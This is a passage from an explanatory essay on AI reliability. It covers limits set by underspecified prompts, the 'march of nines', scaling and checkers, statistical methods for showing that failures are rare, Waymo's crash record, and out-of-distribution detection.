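where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone has seen the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Suppose a company wants a report in one of eight equally likely formats, and the request rules out six of them. Choosing among eight formats takes three bits of information and choosing between the last two takes one, so the prompt supplies two of the three bits and R* is 2/3. More weights or training data cannot supply the missing bit. The company could supply it by stating the format.

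R* is a share of information and doesn't translate directly into a success rate. In this example, the best possible model would choose the right format half the time, not two thirds. For a task whose instructions fully determine the answer, such as arithmetic or a program with a complete specification, R* is 1 and the theorem sets no limit. Majumdar separates missing information that a search or a clarifying question could supply from matters of taste, which have no settled answer and so leave a permanent gap.

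Majumdar also proves that if each step has at least an ε chance of a fatal error, and later steps can never undo an error, the chance of an acceptable output after L steps is at most e^(−εL). This bound is close to the pⁿ formula for agents and depends on the same assumptions. The proof allows a better model to have a smaller ε on a well-specified task. He also shows that a perfect checker that repairs errors along the way would slow the decline. He expects such checks to work better for code than for poetry, because a program can test brackets and data types locally, while the quality of a line may depend on the whole poem.

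Benchmark scores fit the theory loosely. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models' scores have clustered, the best scores are nearly perfect, while on most writing benchmarks the scores have clustered well below the maximum. But writing scores also depend on who judges the writing and how, so the test itself may account for part of the gap, much as disputed images contributed to the predicted 90% plateau under attack. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, which makes it hard to tell how close any real system is to its ceiling.

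### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, recalled a perfect ride in about 2014 in an early car from Waymo, a rival developer. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready. He now regards a demonstration that works 90% of the time as only the first nine, and calls what follows a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his team got through two or three nines during his five years at Tesla. He expects the same slow progress for important software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

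Karpathy meant this as a warning, but constant work per nine is much less than a power law requires. If the first nine takes two years of work, the fourth also takes two years. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the fourth would take about ten billion times as much compute as the first. A power law can still give a constant time per nine if compute grows exponentially. If compute quadrupled every year, an exponent of 0.3 would bring a new nine about every five and a half years, and an exponent of 0.1 about every 17 years. Tesla's two or three nines in five years is faster than either, though its engineers did much more than add compute.

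Karpathy's estimate is an informed recollection. He gave no failure counts and was unsure of the number of nines. Patel also questioned the comparison with other uses of AI. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already have, so putting them to a new use may be more like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy questioned how much of that work developers can now skip, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps, but he agreed that they are more general than a system built only for driving. If Patel is right, developers can skip the work for some early nines in a new field, but his argument doesn't establish how much work the later ones take.

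### How the exponent can change

A scaling curve describes systems built in one way, and developers keep changing their methods. For example, a curve fitted to the early ARC-AGI-3 scores would not have predicted how quickly they rose. But there, average success rose from a very low level, and cutting rare failures may be a different problem. For reliability, it matters most whether a new method reduces the resources needed for each further tenfold cut in the failure rate or only shifts the curve by a fixed amount.

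Changing the training method can raise the exponent, as self-supervised training did with the heart recordings, and so can choosing which examples to train on. The unseen-case calculation assumes that situations turn up at their natural frequency, so the common ones keep recurring in the data. If developers could collect or simulate one example of each situation, starting with the most common, n examples would cover n situations instead of about n^(1/s). For s = 1.5, the exponent would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and a tenfold cut in failures would take 100 times the data instead of 1,000. Reinforcement learning in simulated environments allows some of this, because developers decide which tasks to include, but they still have to think of the rare situations first.

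Checking can take even less computation. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and each of two independent checkers catches 90% of its errors. If the system then corrects the errors they catch, the failure rate falls to 0.01%, or two more nines of reliability, using perhaps a few times as much computation. If neither checker can detect 5% of the errors, the rate falls only to about 0.06%. Adding similar checkers then helps little, because the rate cannot fall below 0.05%. A calculator or a formal proof checker helps more than a second copy of the same model partly because it is less likely to miss the same errors the model misses.

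Repeated attempts have a similar limit. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines systems that succeed if any of several attempts is right. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, yet performance over a set of problems often follows a much slower power law. The paper traces this to a small share of problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds. Suppose a model's attempts succeed half the time on 95% of problems and once in 1,000 on the rest. Ten attempts cut its failure rate from about 52% to 5%, but reaching 0.5% takes about 2,300 attempts.

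Companies combine several of these measures. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel recommends strict output formats, automatic checks, limited retries, and a human reviewer for risky or uncertain cases, but he doesn't report how much each measure reduces failures. A reviewer can make the system more reliable than the model alone, provided the system identifies the cases that need review. Rabanser and colleagues found only uneven progress in that ability.

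## Showing that failures are rare, and the record of self-driving cars

A company that combines automatic checks, retries and human reviewers still has to measure how often the whole system fails. This takes more testing when failures are rarer, and for the most serious failures it can take more than any company could do before release. Self-driving cars are the best place to study the problem because a fleet on public roads drives enough miles to produce counts of rare failures.

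### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a tester who has seen n trials without a failure can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

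p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is probably below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, the rate is probably below 1%, which is two nines of reliability. Showing three nines takes 3,000 trials and four takes 30,000, so each further nine requires ten times as many trials, however hard it was to achieve. If one trial fails, the number needed rises by more than half, to about 4.7/p.

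Good systems often fail such a test. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing the trials without a failure.

The rule also requires that the trials be independent and resemble actual use. Classifying 3,000 patches correctly does not show that a tumour detector is 99.9% reliable if the patches all come from the same ten slides. If the developer updates the model, the old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

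*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

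The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the death rate precisely or to prove an improvement.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
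| Measure a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that a rate 20% below human drivers' is lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, driving about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulation, pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence builds up.

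### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a failure. A tester can learn more by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for language models, which may answer billions of requests after a test with a few thousand. A prompt that passed the test may still have a small chance of producing an unwanted answer on another run. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance for every prompt in the test, then studied how the highest estimates grew with the number of prompts.

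Let Q(n) be the chance of failure that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that it often follows

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.03% chance of causing a failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. The left-hand side has then halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 has a 14% chance of causing a failure and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 37% chance. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failure at all.

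The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In one group of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some predictions must have missed badly. A standard bell curve fitted to all the prompts did worse, with an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. A developer would worry more about underestimates, since they make a model look safer than it is.

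These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did. That assumption fails when people adapt their prompts to the model's weaknesses or find new uses for the model. The forecasts also cannot account for a dangerous kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues checked them only on models from 2024 and for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of prompts, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion requests would be a millionfold increase.

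*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this approach with a more efficient method for estimating each prompt's risk. It then uses extreme value theory to calculate the chance that at least one of n future prompts exceeds a given level of risk. If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds that level, the chance is 1% for 1,000 prompts and 63% for 100,000.

### Whether one robustness score can stand in for another

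Developers who cannot test a model in actual use for long enough may rely on laboratory measures of robustness. That would be reasonable if models that improved on one measure usually improved on the others too. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory tested whether they do in a study funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers trained more than 500 image models to recognise animal species, detect cancer and classify land use from satellite images.

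They gave each model five scores: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly shifted data, ability to recognise very different data, calibration, and resistance to adversarial examples. Nearly all the changes they made to training improved only one of these scores. For example, adding altered copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly shifted data but did not clearly improve calibration or the ability to recognise very different data.

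Pretraining was the main exception. Models that started from a pretrained network did better on several measures at once but lost a little accuracy on familiar data. Pretraining on images paired with text worked best, which fits the results for CLIP. This supports the view that broad data improves robustness in general, though the gain came mainly from one part of the overall score. The other training changes improved some laboratory measures but not others, and the researchers concluded that they may not improve performance in actual use either.

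### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now has the most evidence on how such a system performs in actual use. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

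The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. We calculated the counts from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95% intervals from those counts, treating the human rate as exactly known.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
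| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are large, and chance cannot explain them. The evidence on serious crashes is stronger for some cities than for others. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had no serious crashes in either city. By the rule of three, 67 million miles without one in Los Angeles puts the rate below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. But the 8.6 million miles in Atlanta only put the rate below 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers in Atlanta too, but they have not yet driven enough miles there to show it.

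The figures also don't answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Waymo's total is close to their threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died. The comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and it leaves out human driving on freeways, which the national death rate includes.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so it matters that others can check the data. Federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes the report numbers it used. Its researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In a paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

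Insurance claims are another check because they do not depend on what human drivers report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) finds that the mix of crash types across all companies that file federal reports is consistent with fewer intersection crashes and fewer single-vehicle crashes.

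The size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on how the human crash rate is estimated. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious crashes. It also says that it cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and that its cities have no significant snow.

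The human average also includes people who were drunk, distracted or tired. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol alone to 41% of fatal crashes. If sober and attentive drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs. The average is the right comparison for asking whether replacing current drivers would prevent injuries, but a stricter one is right for judging how well the system drives.

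Waymo's advantage has not visibly grown with experience. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a comparison at 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes, and the figure at 271 million miles is 82%. The service expanded into new cities and more difficult areas in between, so its driving may have improved more than these figures suggest. Some of the remaining crashes may also be beyond the system's control. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, where the reduction was only 48%, and the figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. A car that never made a mistake would still be in some rear-end collisions, so its crash rate would not fall to zero.

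### Failures in unusual conditions

A system can have an excellent crash rate and still handle a particular situation badly. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Stopped school buses, like the stop sign printed on a shirt, are a small part of ordinary driving. Most cars that wrongly pass one hurt nobody, so the error would hardly affect Waymo's injury rate unless a car hit a child. Finding such failures requires checking for broken rules as well as crashes.

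The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the staff could not answer quickly. A car waiting for help on an ordinary day causes little trouble. But when hundreds face the same problem together, the trials are no longer independent, and millions of uneventful miles are weak evidence of what will happen.

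The whole fleet runs the same software, so such failures are more likely to coincide than the mistakes of separate human drivers. Shared software can also make them easier to correct, because one update changes every car. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in a 2025 interview that something a person meets perhaps once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or month. Each such event can become a training example if someone recognises it as a problem.

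### How much of the record is due to scale

In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported direct evidence that scale improves driving models. They trained models on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users will move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law in training compute, as it does for language models. Results also improved with scale when the models controlled a car in simulation, which is closer to actual use than predicting recorded movements.

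That finding concerns the average performance of one part of the system, while a crash rate depends on all of it, including the sensors, the detailed maps, the choice of streets and the people who help remotely. Nobody has published the crash rate of a Waymo car with a smaller model or without its maps, so we can't tell from the record how much each part contributes.

Waymo's design reduces how much the model has to generalise. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The company therefore keeps the cars in conditions close to its training data instead of relying on a model that can cope anywhere. Drago Anguelov, who leads AI research at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that handling situations with almost no training examples was still an open research problem, and that the company therefore supplemented machine learning with expert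 knowledge. In 2025, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, still said the cars could drive themselves only within specific areas and conditions.

The safety record is real despite these restrictions. The human drivers in the comparison used similar streets, and passengers benefit whether a larger model or a better map prevents the crashes. But because of the restrictions, the record shows only that a company can achieve a very low rate of serious crashes with a large model, several other safeguards and a controlled area of use. To show that scale alone could do the same, a company would need comparable crash data from cars with fewer sensors, no detailed maps and no remote help, on streets their developers had not prepared for.

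### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Systems commonly stop or hand over to a person when an input is unfamiliar, as a car does when it asks for help at a dark traffic light. The system must first recognize that the input is unfamiliar, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A detector gives each input a score, often based on the model's confidence or on how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples. If the score crosses a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar.

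If more accurate models were also better at detecting unfamiliar images, rare failures would become less dangerous as accuracy rose. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, using 56 image classifiers with the same network design and ImageNet training images but different training methods. They applied 21 detectors to each classifier and measured how well each detector separated ImageNet photographs from images in eight other collections.

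Detection of unfamiliar images improved as accuracy on familiar images rose to about 76%, the level the standard training method reaches, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.082 above it. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that raise accuracy by, for example, blending two photographs into one. Such methods compress the network's internal representations, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

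A correlation of −0.082 is very weak, and a few detectors showed little or no decline. The rise also came largely from one unusual group, the classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which had low accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection than that detection gets worse as accuracy improves. Every classifier had the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how larger models would perform. Earlier studies that compared different network designs found that more accurate models were usually better at detection.

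Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise the more basic objection that a network's features and confidence may not reveal whether an image is unfamiliar. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so its representations of the two overlapped. A detector based on distance scored an AUC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Confidence can also mislead, because the network may be unsure about a familiar image that could belong to either of two classes, and confident about an unfamiliar one that strongly resembles a single class.

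To see whether a better detector could solve the problem, the researchers trained one on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a developer would not have the unfamiliar ones beforehand. Even this detector could not fully separate the two using the network's features on difficult collections. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and datasets do not remove the underlying mismatch, because a classifier still learns to distinguish the classes it knows, not to recognise what lies outside them. Detectors may still be useful in practice, and they achieve reasonable results on some benchmarks.

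Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets an unfamiliar scene once every 10,000 miles. If its detector also mistakenly flags an ordinary scene once every 100 miles, remote staff will receive about 40,000 unnecessary requests a week and at most 400 prompted by unfamiliar scenes. Raising the threshold would reduce the requests, but the cars would also miss more unfamiliar scenes and drive on through them.
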